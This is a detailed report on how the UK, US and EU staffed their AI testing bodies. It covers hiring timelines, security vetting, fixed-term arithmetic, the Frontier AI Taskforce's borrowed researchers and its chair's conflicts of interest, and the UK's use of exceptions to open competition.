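# How governments staffed their AI testing bodies: hiring rules, secondments and pay

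## How governments hire, and where the time goes

Since 2023, several governments have set up public bodies to test or supervise advanced AI systems. Their staff try to find out, for example, whether a new model could help someone break into computer networks or build a biological weapon. The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, implements and enforces the EU AI Act.

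All three bodies needed specialists whom private companies also wanted, and the ordinary rules of public employment made it hard to hire them. Those rules are based on open competition, in which a department advertises a post and gives it to the best candidate in a formal comparison. Each government found a lawful way around part of this procedure. AISI appointed people without open competition. The US institute made direct-hire appointments, which don't require an agency to rank applicants against each other. The AI Office hired contract agents, who are EU employees without a permanent post. How much time these methods save depends on which steps of the ordinary procedure take longest.

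### From vacancy to first day

Before a job is advertised, a manager has to show that the task needs another person and that there is money to pay one. *Getting Federal Hiring Right from the Start*, a post by the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy research group, lists allocating a budget first, then checking the need against existing staffing plans. These checks protect taxpayers from funding unplanned jobs and make it harder for a manager to invent a job for a friend. The *Hiring Elements End-to-End Hiring Roadmap* from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's central personnel agency, suggests one day to validate the need and one more to file and approve the request. That schedule can only work where the budget and staffing plan already exist, and a new body may have neither.

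Next the agency writes down what the job involves, decides how to assess applicants and publishes an advertisement, so that people without contacts in the agency can apply too. The *FFAS 80-day Hiring Roadmap*, the US Department of Agriculture's version of the OPM model, allows up to ten days for the job analysis and assessment plan, up to three for drafting the advertisement, and five to ten for running it. It allows up to ten more days for checking qualifications and up to fifteen for interviews.

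Governments compare candidates formally so that the ablest applicant gets the job and others can see that this happened. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates appointments to the UK civil service, describes part of its role as assuring the public that appointments are based on merit. But a formal comparison may not identify the ablest applicant. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) reported that 90% of US job announcements open to the public relied solely on applicants' own answers to a questionnaire and a résumé review by personnel staff. These methods are a weak way to choose someone whose job involves attacking a language model's safeguards.

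Someone must also approve the salary. Pay bands keep the wage bill predictable and stop two people in the same grade from earning very different sums because one negotiated harder. In Britain each department sets its own bands, so they have this effect only within a department. *Civil service workforce* (2023), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending auditor, found that median pay for digital specialists at Grade 6, a rank below the senior civil service, ranged from £60,400 in one department to £73,500 in another.

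In a conflict check, officials establish whether the recruit could profit personally from decisions in the new job, for example because they own company shares or an employer is holding a job open for them. The recruit may then have to sell the shares or stay out of certain decisions. In security vetting, investigators look into the recruit's past to assess the risk that they would abuse access to secrets or sensitive systems. The UK has three main levels of clearance: the Counter Terrorist Check, the Security Check and, at the top, Developed Vetting. The best-known American levels are Secret and Top Secret.

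### What the published figures measure

MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that US federal agencies took an average of 101 days to hire someone in fiscal year 2024, and that a federal hiring plan directs them to take fewer than 80. The plan followed an order President Trump signed on his first day back in office. The Federation of American Scientists breaks the 101 days into 55 from the hiring request to an accepted offer and 46 more until the start date. Nearly half of the wait therefore comes after the candidate accepts, and a quicker competition would not shorten that part.

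The British average in the National Audit Office's report is almost identical, at 100 calendar days, with 84 in the fastest department and 122 in the slowest. But the two figures cover different parts of the hiring process. The British count runs from the job advertisement to the end of basic pre-employment checks, so it leaves out approval of the post and all security vetting. Later British figures are much lower. In *Civil Servants*, a ministerial answer to a parliamentary question, Georgia Gould (2024) gave departmental medians of between 25 and 69 days for grades up to Grade 6. However, very slow cases raise an average but barely affect a median, so we cannot tell from these figures whether, or by how much, hiring sped up.

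Vetting adds more time. The National Audit Office reported averages of 52 days for a Counter Terrorist Check, 59 for a Security Check and 171 for Developed Vetting, though only five of the 16 main departments could supply comparable data. Newer averages are hard to find. In *Vetting*, another ministerial answer, Dan Jarvis (2025) said the vetting service was meeting its targets but declined to give times.

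The Performance Accountability Council oversees US federal vetting. Its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) shows that cases for high-risk posts took 148 days from start to finish in the first three months of 2026, down from 205 in the previous quarter but still above the target of 75. The 80-day hiring model leaves very little time for vetting. The version that Treasury's Administrative Resource Center uses allows ten days for security and pre-employment checks.

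Deciding on an investigation's findings can take longer than the investigation itself. For staff of defence contractors who need a Top Secret clearance, ClearanceJobs, a trade site, reported a total of 243 days, of which the investigation took 97 and the decision 126. More investigators alone would not have eliminated the delay for these contractors, though their total may not apply to civil servants.

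All of these numbers may be unreliable. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that 86% of the timeliness data it analysed were inaccurate, a third of them by 20% or more, and that much of the data Congress and the public saw for 2020 to 2024 understated how long clearances took. Agencies say they have since corrected the method. *The watchdog gets watched* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that GAO's inspector general found GAO had been inconsistent about when its own hiring process began.

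### Why AI specialists strain the system

A hundred-day hiring process is a bigger problem when other employers hire faster. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) reports that when AISI asked for help in 2024, the people it wanted were used to going from application to first day in about a week. The Commission cites no survey for this and is describing its own success, so the week is better read as what candidates expected than as a measured average. Even if the true figure were a month, a company could hire and settle in a researcher while a department was still checking application forms.

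Vetting adds to the delay. The chair of the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee (2024) warned at a hearing that slow clearance leads candidates to take jobs that do not require it.

Governments also struggle to match what AI companies pay. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group that studied how the US government could call up AI experts in an emergency, judged that keeping hundreds of them on staff at competitive salaries would be prohibitively expensive and probably impossible under existing pay ceilings. One US authority for bringing in outside experts capped pay at about $163,000 a year in 2025. AI companies also pay in shares and options, which no ministry can offer. Recruits who hold such shares may have to sell them to avoid a conflict of interest, which is a lot to ask of someone who plans to serve for only a few months.

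Few people have the necessary skills. AISI's department told the Commission that it could not find those skills anywhere else in government. The Institute for Law & AI counts hundreds of safety and security researchers at companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and describes the US government's teams, including CAISI, as small and overstretched. Some capable people outside the companies are independent researchers with only a bachelor's degree, and a screening system based on advanced degrees and long résumés is likely to reject them. Personnel staff who lack technical knowledge would struggle to notice the mistake.

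Many of the specialists in the United States are foreign nationals, and only US citizens can obtain a security clearance, so a faster clearance process would not help them. The Institute for Law & AI notes a partial exception in small non-profits, whose researchers are more likely to be citizens, partly because these organisations can less easily sponsor visas.

### The step that sets the total

Whether shortening the competition, the most visible part of the hiring procedure, would save time depends on what other steps are under way at the same time.

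Suppose a ministry wants to hire a specialist in model testing through an open competition that takes three months. Her vetting starts on the day she applies and takes six months, and she cannot begin work until it is complete, so she starts after six months. If the ministry replaced the competition with a one-week selection, she would still start after six months. The ministry would have given up an open contest without saving any time.

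Steps that run side by side take as long as the longest of them; steps that run one after another take the sum. So the same reform has quite different results under other arrangements:

| How the ministry arranges vetting (invented figures) | Start date with a three-month competition | Start date with a one-week selection | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month vetting alongside the competition | 6 months | 6 months | None |
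| Six-month vetting after the competition | 9 months | 6 months and 1 week | Almost 3 months |
| Three-week preliminary check alongside; full vetting continues after she starts | 3 months | 3 weeks | About 10 weeks |

The bottom row is closer to American practice than the long vetting times suggest. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80% of workers who undergo vetting do not have to wait for the final decision. They start on a preliminary determination, based on a clean form, fingerprints and a few of the most revealing checks. In spring 2026, this determination took 24 days for high-risk posts. The 80% estimate is uncertain because only about half of the agencies had sent in data, and a tester whose first task involves classified results may well have to wait for the final decision. Still,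 many recruits can start before full vetting ends, so a shorter competition would let them start sooner.

However, the Institute for Law & AI found that hiring through the American routes that require no competition has still taken three to six months on average. That is no faster than the government-wide average of 101 days. The comparison is imperfect because specialist posts may take longer to fill for other reasons, but it suggests that agreements, legal reviews and clearances took up much of the time that skipping competition should have saved.

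### What fixed terms cost

Several of the devices bring people in for a limited period, and here some simple arithmetic applies. In a body of constant size, the number of staff equals the number who join each year multiplied by the average number of years they stay. If no one may stay longer than T years, the average stay cannot exceed T, and the body must therefore replace at least 1/T of its staff every year. With 90 specialists on two-year terms that means 45 replacements a year. On six-year terms it means 15. (Where a contract is renewable, T is the maximum including renewals.)

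This is a minimum, because early departures raise the number, and they are common in government. The Federation of American Scientists counted 33,802 US civil servants who quit within their first year of service in fiscal 2023. Departures can also cluster, which the average doesn't show. If a new institute hires all 90 people in the same month on two-year terms, all 90 terms end together two years later.

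Slow hiring and short terms make each other worse. If each of those 45 posts stands empty for 100 days while the body looks for a successor, the body loses 4,500 days a year, or roughly 12 years of one person's work. With six-year terms, it would lose about four. A well-run body knows when fixed terms end and can avoid most of this gap by starting its search early, but it cannot so easily avoid the months a newcomer spends learning what the predecessor knew.

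### Judging a device

A hiring method can be judged by how much time it saved, counted to the first day at work rather than to the offer, and by which people it brought in that the ordinary route would have missed. Speed can hurt on the second measure. OPM warns managers that a process that moves too quickly may overlook a qualified candidate, while a slow one may lose the best.

The third question concerns capture, which happens when a public body's decisions come to favour the firms it oversees. In a testing body, the most likely route is through staff who hold shares in those firms, will return to one or hope to get a job at one. The last question concerns continuity, because a body loses knowledge, relationships and working time when people leave and it has to replace them. The answers are connected. A two-year appointment may attract a researcher who would never join the civil service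 for life, but within a year or so that researcher will be thinking about the next employer, which may well be a company whose models the body tests.

Staff numbers are hard to compare because each of these bodies defines its headcount differently. One figure may cover only technical staff and another everyone on the payroll, while a researcher on loan may be counted by the university that lent her. Counts can also differ in how they treat part-time work. The Institute for Government's *Whitehall Monitor 2026* (2026), an annual study of the UK civil service, mostly counts full-time equivalents, so a person who works three days a week counts as 0.6. The official statistics it uses are rounded to the nearest five, which hardly matters for a ministry of thousands but can hide several departures from a team of thirty.

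## The UK Frontier AI Taskforce: an outside chair and borrowed researchers

In April 2023 the British government committed £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce, which would study the most capable AI systems. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose system such as the one behind ChatGPT.) In June the government chose an outsider, Ian Hogarth, to run the taskforce. Hogarth had founded the concert service Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and he had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. Ministers renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November.

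An outside chair is someone from business or academia whom ministers put at the head of a public body, while officials remain responsible for its money and staff. Appointing one can be much faster than hiring a team. According to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), the transcript of a House of Lords hearing that September, Hogarth did the job unpaid and on top of his day job. Nobody had to approve a salary or fit him into a grade, and the government's announcement doesn't mention a competition for the post. The remaining step was the check for conflicts of interest, which was bound to be lengthy because Hogarth was a professional investor in AI companies.

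### What the chair could decide

*Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, a UK government press notice of 18 June 2023, announced that Hogarth would report directly to the Prime Minister, then Rishi Sunak, and to the Technology Secretary. The head of a new team in a department normally reports to the minister through several layers of officials and has no regular access to the Prime Minister. Hogarth could take a problem with another part of government straight to the Prime Minister, who could settle it.

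Ministers also promised the Taskforce the same "agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce, which secured Covid-19 vaccines for Britain and whose first chair, Kate Bingham, was also a venture capitalist. Delegated authority lets a body take certain decisions, usually about spending, without asking a higher level each time. The government called the Vaccine Taskforce a success but cited no review of it, and the two jobs were quite different. The vaccine team had to sign large contracts with manufacturers before anyone knew which vaccines would work, so approving purchases quickly mattered a great deal. Hogarth mainly needed to recruit people, and permission to spend does not make researchers more willing to leave a company or shorten their security vetting. Even a very favourable review of the vaccine team would therefore be weak evidence that the same arrangement suits a body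 whose main task is recruitment.

How much authority Hogarth received is also unclear. Ministers set no spending limit in the notice and did not list the decisions he could take alone. In the first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), published on 7 September, Hogarth called his team "a start-up inside government" but added that it followed the same rules as everyone else. The permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant, was the accounting officer and so answered personally to Parliament for the use of public money. The Treasury's usual spending controls and the department's ordinary conflict-of-interest policy also applied. A department can let a chair make decisions under these conditions, but Hogarth was not independent of the department. His unusual power seems to have come more from his access to the Prime Minister than from any formal right to spend.

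The money helped because Hogarth did not have to wait for a budget before hiring. He told the Lords committee that so far he had spent it mainly on bringing researchers into government. Baroness Harding, a member of the committee, said £100 million should buy quite a lot of them. If each researcher cost £150,000 a year including overheads (an invented figure), ten would cost £1.5 million a year, a small fraction of the fund. But Hogarth said companies were offering candidates ten times as much to stay where they were, and a bigger budget doesn't by itself allow a department to pay one person more. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning who gave evidence beside him, thought the £100 million was modest. He described it as spread over five years and compared it with the roughly £7 billion that the national research funding body spends in one year.

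Hogarth ran the Taskforce with a career official, Ollie Ilott, who came from Downing Street, where he had led the Prime Minister's domestic private office. Before that, Ilott had run the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team. As director he led the civil servants, while Hogarth recruited researchers, dealt with AI companies and spoke for the Taskforce in public. The first progress report contains no formal division of duties, so this description is based on what each man visibly did. The pairing makes sense because Hogarth was part-time and, by his own account, still learning to "speak 'civil service'". The Taskforce needed someone there all week who knew how to get a contract signed or a security pass issued.

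### Ten researchers, or fifty years

When Hogarth arrived, the department had only one researcher with experience of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems of the day. Nitarshan Rajkumar had worked in the field for three years and had paused his PhD to join in April. By the hearing on 12 September there were ten, ranging from PhD level to professor.

That was fast. The department's register of Hogarth's interests dates his appointment to 12 June, 92 days before the hearing. An ordinary competition takes 100 days on average in Britain, so one that opened the day he was appointed would probably not have produced any recruits by the hearing. But we can't tell how many of the ten had started work. Five days before the hearing, Hogarth had written that his research director "will join". He also did not explain which appointment routes the ten had taken, or whether any used an exception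 from open competition.

In both progress reports, Hogarth preferred to measure the research team by its total years of frontier AI experience. That total rose from three years in June to more than 50 after 11 weeks, by his count. On 30 October he announced in the second progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) that the Taskforce had "tripled the capacity" of the research team, to 150 years. He presented the measure as a way to hold himself accountable, and it is better than publishing no figure, but it is a poor guide to how much work a team can do.

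The Taskforce's combined experience tripled from about 50 years in September to 150 in October, but Hogarth gave no October headcount, so the number of researchers is unclear. The ten people in September averaged roughly five years each. If the October recruits were similar, 150 years would mean about 30 researchers. If they were senior academics who raised the average to ten years, it would mean only 15, half as many people to run tests.

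A professor with 20 years in the field also adds 20 to the total whether she works five days a week or one, and whether she stays for three years or leaves after the summit. Two such professors and ten beginners with a year each would make 50 years, as would ten people with five years each, but the two teams would be good at very different things. If ten researchers stay for another year, the total grows by ten years without a single new hire. And since "frontier" has no fixed meaning, somebody had to decide which parts of each person's career to count.

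On 30 October Hogarth described the Taskforce as 18 weeks old, but counting from the official date of his appointment, he had been chair for 20 weeks, so his figure makes his pace look slightly faster. The difference is small, but a comparison with another government's pace is only fair if both counts start from the same event.

Later figures are easier to interpret. In AISI's *Third progress report*, the institute counted people and reported 23 new researchers since October.

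### Who was on loan

Government announcements tended to list everyone who worked with the Taskforce together, though their legal positions differed a good deal. A department pays its employees and gives them instructions. A secondee works in the department but remains employed elsewhere and will normally go back. A partner's staff never join the department, which can only ask for what the partner has agreed to do. The table shows what the Taskforce and the press published about the best-known researchers.

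| Researcher | Home organisation | Known terms | Known length of stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | A PhD programme, which he paused | Employee of the department | From April 2023, before the Taskforce had a chair |
| Yarin Gal | University of Oxford | Research director; kept his post as associate professor | None in either progress report |
| David Krueger | University of Cambridge | Helped to plan the research programme | The run-up to the November summit |
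| Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang | Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit | Secondment | None in either progress report |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI until she joined | Member of the team | Still at the institute years later |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Humane Intelligence, as chief executive | "Working with" the Taskforce | None in either progress report |
| Heidy Khlaaf | Trail of Bits, a security company | Led the partner's work on cybersecurity | None in either progress report |

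In the two reports, Hogarth explicitly described only Siddarth and Huang as secondees, who came to develop tests of AI's effects on society. Gal may also have been on secondment, from Oxford, or he may have had a part-time government contract alongside his university one. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* calls Krueger's role consultative, which suggests he gave advice rather than held a post. Even Rajkumar's position is slightly unclear. Hogarth wrote that the department employed Rajkumar, but told the Lords that Rajkumar was the Secretary of State's special adviser, a title that in Britain usually means a minister's political appointee.

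These distinctions affect both conflicts of interest and how long people stay. An academic who keeps her chair can return to it, so a short stint in government carries little risk for her, and she has no need to look for work at an AI company afterwards. But she may leave as soon as term begins. Leung gave up a job at OpenAI, where she had led work on the governance of advanced AI, and she stayed. When the institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* named her as the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser. One career proves little, but hers is the best evidence in this group that someone who joined during the rush could stay.

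The Taskforce had 11 partner organisations by the end of October. Two tested AI systems for dangerous abilities. ARC Evals studied whether a model could copy itself and operate without human help, and Apollo Research looked for deceptive behaviour. Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety did broader safety research. RAND and Gryphon Scientific were research organisations, Trail of Bits worked on cybersecurity, and Advai and Faculty were British AI companies. The other two partners were OpenMined, which built tools for sharing access to data and models, and the Collective Intelligence Project.

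Partnerships gave Hogarth working teams within weeks. ARC Evals had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, and a department building the same group from scratch would have had to recruit its members one by one, then wait while they learned to work together. But when the work ends, the experience stays with the partner. Hogarth's progress reports give no contract values or end dates, and they describe the partnerships in terms ranging from "working closely" to "engaging with". Some of the 11 partners may have been paid contractors and others little more than friendly contacts.

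The Taskforce's team was also not clearly separate from its partners. Hogarth credited "our research team and partners" jointly with hundreds of published papers. His first report names Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety both as partners and as places where members of his team had gained experience. Paul Christiano, who sat on the Taskforce's advisory board, had co-founded the centre to which ARC Evals belonged. Such overlap is hard to avoid in so small a field, but it means that some of the Taskforce's advisers had ties to organisations that worked for it.

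### Hogarth's investments

Hogarth had his own financial ties to AI companies. ITPro's *Who is Ian Hogarth, the UK’s new leader for AI safety?* reported that he had invested in more than 40 start-ups. Some of them built the kind of system that the Taskforce was going to test, so he could lose money if its researchers found a serious danger in a start-up's model, or gain money if they praised it.

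The government acknowledged the problem in the notes to its June announcement. Hogarth had agreed, among other steps, to sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. At the September hearing he told the Lords that he and the permanent secretary, Sarah Munby, had gone through every investment he had made. He said the sales were "reasonably expensive" for him and that there was "some definite lunacy" in giving up valuable shares for an unpaid job.

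Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, did not accuse Hogarth of anything. She thought conflicts were inevitable when someone came into public service from industry, and that publishing the arrangements would protect him. Hogarth said he welcomed scrutiny, but that publication should wait until the sales were complete because commercial negotiations were ongoing. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Letter from the Chair to Sarah Munby, Permanent Secretary* (2023) followed on 22 September.

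In her reply of 19 October, Munby (2023) confirmed that she and Hogarth had signed a joint statement setting out the measures. She declined to publish it because it was commercially sensitive, but she gave an outline and offered Stowell a meeting. They had examined his direct and indirect holdings in detail, each holding would get its own remedy, and the department would check again as the Taskforce's work changed. She wrote that they "are putting in place" these remedies, so the work was still unfinished four months after Hogarth's appointment.

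There was a case for keeping prices and negotiations secret, because a buyer who knows that the seller has to sell can offer less, and the value of shares in a private company is not public. It is much harder to see why the department could not publish a rule that Hogarth must stay out of certain decisions. Without the names of the companies, Parliament could not check whether he was following it.

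At the hearing, Ben Brooks of Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, sat on the same panel as Hogarth and warmly welcomed his appointment. The department later listed Stability AI among Hogarth's conflicting investments. Brooks may well have been sincere, but the committee could have judged his praise better if it had already seen that list.

*Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology updated in February 2025, gives most of the missing information. It identifies four investments within the Taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Hogarth had sold his shares in the first three and arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI. He had agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had an interest, and not to pass confidential information to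 outside businesses.

Selling shares in a private company can take months, and in that time a chair would still profit if the company did well. Under the agreement, the department therefore calculated the sale price as of June 2023, when Hogarth took the job. If a holding was worth £100,000 then and £150,000 on the day of the sale, he would receive £100,000. He had nothing to gain from any rise during the delay, including one his own decisions might cause. A government that wants to appoint an investor quickly could use the same rule to let the person start before the sales are complete.

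Two gaps remained in the handling of Hogarth's conflicts of interest. He continued to work at Plural and promised to stay out of its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within the institute's scope, but the agreement made an allowance for interests he held as a minority passive investor in a collective fund. He had also invested in Faculty. The department judged that Faculty lay outside the Taskforce's scope, which is odd because the company was one of its 11 partners. Hogarth sold those shares anyway, but the register doesn't give a date for the sale, so we don't know whether it came before or after the partnership began.

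Some critics thought the problem went far beyond the chair. The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), a campaign group's report, called the Taskforce "riddled with conflicts of interest" and objected to how many members were close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes catastrophic risks from AI very seriously. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) carried the findings just before the summit. The argument rests largely on where people had worked and whom they knew. Those ties are a good reason to ask for disclosure, but they don't show what anyone decided. These backgrounds were also why the Taskforce hired them, since almost everyone who had worked on frontier models had done so at a company or in a small circle of safety organisations.

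A harder case involved Matt Clifford, vice-chair of the Taskforce's advisory board, who also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research. In 2026 he took a job at Anthropic and planned to keep the ARIA post. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), dated 4 September, the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked the government whether any conflict was too serious to be handled by recusal, meaning stepping out of certain decisions. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that the department had already approved a set of controls, and that ARIA was a customer of Anthropic. Clifford resigned from ARIA within days. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) quotes his explanation that he did not want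 the new job to become a distraction. Hogarth could remain chair by selling his Anthropic shares, but Clifford's conflict came from the job itself, so he had to choose between the two roles.

### The chair, the Prime Minister and the deadline

Several of the Taskforce's advantages predated Hogarth, although he is the obvious person to credit for its speed and wrote the reports that describe it. The £100 million dated from April. Michelle Donelan, who was Technology Secretary before and after the summer, had recruited Rajkumar herself. Leading AI companies had also promised the Taskforce early or priority access to their models, according to the June notice that announced Hogarth's appointment. That was too early for Hogarth to have won the promise himself. The companies wanted good relations with a Prime Minister who was making AI one of his causes.

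Sunak's support continued to matter after June. He released Ilott from his own office, and Downing Street's data science team helped the researchers get computing power. Even with his support, the Taskforce was still working with the companies at the end of October to get the access they had promised.

Hogarth's contribution is clearest in recruitment. In the second progress report he called persuading leading researchers to join the government his hardest challenge, and admitted that he could not compete on pay. He could offer them important work and colleagues they respected. An experienced official could have offered the same, but fewer of these researchers would have known that official. After a trip to California, Hogarth described AI researchers who had urged their friends to join, and others who had used their goodwill with company leaders to help the Taskforce. This is his own account,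 and he had good reason to present it favourably. I still expect an outsider with his contacts to find people whom a job advertisement would miss. The Taskforce also advertised for research and software engineers on LinkedIn, according to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*.

The third influence was the AI Safety Summit, which Britain was to host on 1 and 2 November. The fixed date made it easier to borrow people. An academic such as Krueger, at Cambridge, could help for eight weeks without rearranging his career. His role, like the work with ARC Evals and the Center for AI Safety, was tied to the run-up to the summit. The date also gave officials a reason to deal with the Taskforce's requests first.

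It also narrowed the work. When Harding pointed out that the advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, Hogarth replied that he had to take things in order and had put national security first, with the summit seven weeks away. He pointed to one member with a different background, the family doctor Helen Stokes-Lampard. For the first day of the summit, his team prepared ten-minute demonstrations of four kinds of risk: misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Such demonstrations can get a minister's attention, but they are very different from the routine testing of new models that the Taskforce was meant to make possible.

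The deadline does not seem to have been the main cause of the speed, because recruitment should then have dropped sharply after the summit. The institute's 23 new researchers since October suggest that it did not, although some may have accepted before November, and a permanent institute is easier to join than a temporary taskforce. Hogarth and Sunak both stayed in their posts in the months after the summit, so the later hiring cannot be used to separate the chair's influence from the Prime Minister's. I think Sunak's backing mattered most, because without the money and the promise of access to models, Hogarth would have had little to offer the researchers he knew. Once he had both, his contacts probably determined which researchers came, and the summit determined how soon.

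Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October. A week later, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter to Stowell, described it as a more permanent structure for the Taskforce's work. It would test advanced systems and support research, but not act as a regulator. With no end date, the new body could not rely on academics who were free only until November. The chair, who had joined to get the Taskforce ready for the summit, also stayed on and kept his role at Plural. The department's register lists his terms as running until December 2025.

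## The UK AI Security Institute: appointments without open competition

When AISI replaced the Taskforce in November 2023, it needed a lawful way to quickly hire staff who would stay for years. Section 10 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to choose civil servants on merit, after fair and open competition. According to the Civil Service Commission's page *Exceptions*, section 12 lets the Commission make exceptions if the needs of the civil service justify it, or if the civil service is joining an employment scheme that the government has asked major employers to support. AISI's case relied on the first ground.

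### What an exception removes

The Civil Service Commission's *Recruitment Principles 2018* (2018) set out how departments must compare candidates in an open competition. A panel of at least two people assesses them against the published criteria, ranks those who could do the job and recommends the one at the top. In campaigns that stay open for months and fill several posts, the department must make sure that nobody it hires did worse than somebody it turned down.

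That rule is awkward for a body that needs to hire quickly. Suppose an excellent engineer applies in the first week of a long campaign. Before making her an offer, AISI would have to be confident that she would still be among the best applicants when the campaign closed. With an exception to the rule, it only has to decide whether she is good enough, and can hire her before another employer does.

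The Civil Service Commission lists ten exceptions to open competition, three of which could suit AISI's specialists. Exception 1 covers temporary appointments where the need is too urgent, or the job too short, for a full competition. Exception 3 covers secondments from outside the civil service. Exception 4 covers highly specialist skills that the civil service lacks, when a competition probably wouldn't find anyone suitable in time. Each allows appointments of up to two years. A department needs the Commission's approval to go beyond that, or to use a second exception for the same person within 12 months.

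Every AISI appointment in the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2*, a list covering part of 2025, used Exception 1, although Exception 4 seems well suited to AISI. Other departments rarely use Exception 4 either. It accounted for five of the 461 requests that the Commission considered in 2024–25.

The Civil Service Commission's *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024) points out that the legal basis for Exception 1 is how urgent or brief the job is. Rare skills are not part of that basis. AISI could easily show urgency in 2024, when it was still building its teams. The urgency argument gets weaker as the institute gets older, especially for jobs such as Head of Testing or Chief Information Security Officer, which AISI will presumably need for as long as it exists.

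### Approval before there is a candidate

Departments can approve many exceptions themselves. They must ask the Commission first if the post is at Pay Band 2 of the senior civil service, usually a director's job, or if the salary reaches that band's minimum, which was £88,000 in March 2018. AISI's specialists could meet this requirement on salary alone. The 2025 list puts a research engineer at Pay Band 2 alongside the Head of Testing, almost certainly because of the engineer's salary.

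Under the ordinary procedure, a department chooses a candidate, fills in a form from the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions Forms* page and waits for a decision. The Commission very rarely refuses a request. In 2024–25 it considered 126 requests for new appointments at this level, approved 114 as submitted and 12 in part, and refused none. The greater risk for AISI was that a candidate would accept another job while the request was pending.

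The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) took the problem to the Commission in 2024. Besides the shortage of skills inside government, its business case rested on urgency, because AISI had to start work quickly to meet a strategic goal. Together they piloted a "class approval", in which the Commission approves a certain number of appointments before the department knows whom it will appoint. (A bulk approval also covers several appointments, but the department has to name the people first.)

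The Civil Service Commission set conditions on the types of role AISI could fill and required its selection process to include technical and behavioural interviews. AISI reported regularly on the appointments, and the Commission checked that they met the conditions. At first the approval covered only a small number of people. After AISI improved its selection process and reporting, the Commission raised the number DSIT could appoint, an arrangement it called "earned autonomy". The Commission's account doesn't give either number.

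Suppose the Commission takes two weeks over each request (an invented figure) and AISI hires 15 people over six months. If AISI seeks approval case by case, each of the 15 waits two weeks between the final interview and a firm offer. With a class approval, AISI waits two weeks once, before it interviews any of them.

The drawback of a class approval is that nobody outside the department reviews each appointment in advance. In a case-by-case request, the Commission can ask why the department chose a candidate and what conflicts of interest she has. Under a class approval, it learns the details later, when she may already have started. The department is responsible for background checks under both methods.

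The pilot needed no new law because the 2018 principles already allowed the Commission to except "classes of appointment" in exceptional circumstances. The Commission issued ten class approvals in 2024–25. One let the Ministry of Defence bring in Australians for up to five years to learn how to build and run nuclear-powered submarines, and another covered digital specialists seconded to the Central Digital and Data Office. In January 2026 the Commission reported that it had extended the AISI approach to other organisations, though it didn't name them.

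### Counting the exceptions

Each month the Commission publishes the senior exceptions it has approved individually, and every six months it publishes those made under class or bulk approvals. The monthly lists, such as the Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions at and above Pay Band 2* (November 2025), give the person's name, the job, the exception and its length. Before October 2024, the Commission published this information only once a year.

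These lists don't include junior posts. The best evidence on those is DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request about the weeks after the July 2024 election.

| Period | AISI exceptions | Grade | Type | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 July to 19 August 2024 | 5 | One Grade 7; four Senior Executive Officers, the rank below | Not stated | Not stated |
| 4 April to 24 October 2025 | 15 | All Pay Band 2, by grade or salary | All Exception 1 | All 24 months |

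The two rows cover different grades, so the rise from five to 15 doesn't show that AISI was using exceptions more often. Neither row is a full-year total. The first covers less than seven weeks, and the second includes only appointments under class approvals and omits anyone whose name the Commission withheld for confidentiality. For 2024, DSIT's text mentions 14 appointments across the department, but its table has 15 rows.

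A separate DSIT answer, also titled *Response* (2024), describes 13 exceptions in July and three in August as typical for the department, and states that many recent ones were for AISI's technical staff. AISI also accounts for 15 of the 33 entries on the 2025 list, the only ones in which a department hired people directly. The other 18 were secondments, mostly of lawyers lent to the competition regulator for five to eight months.

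AISI had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. Its undated advertisement for a *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations* also gives a total of around 250, and its current careers page has no newer figure. Fifteen appointments in under seven months is a lot for a body of that size, though not all fifteen were to technical jobs.

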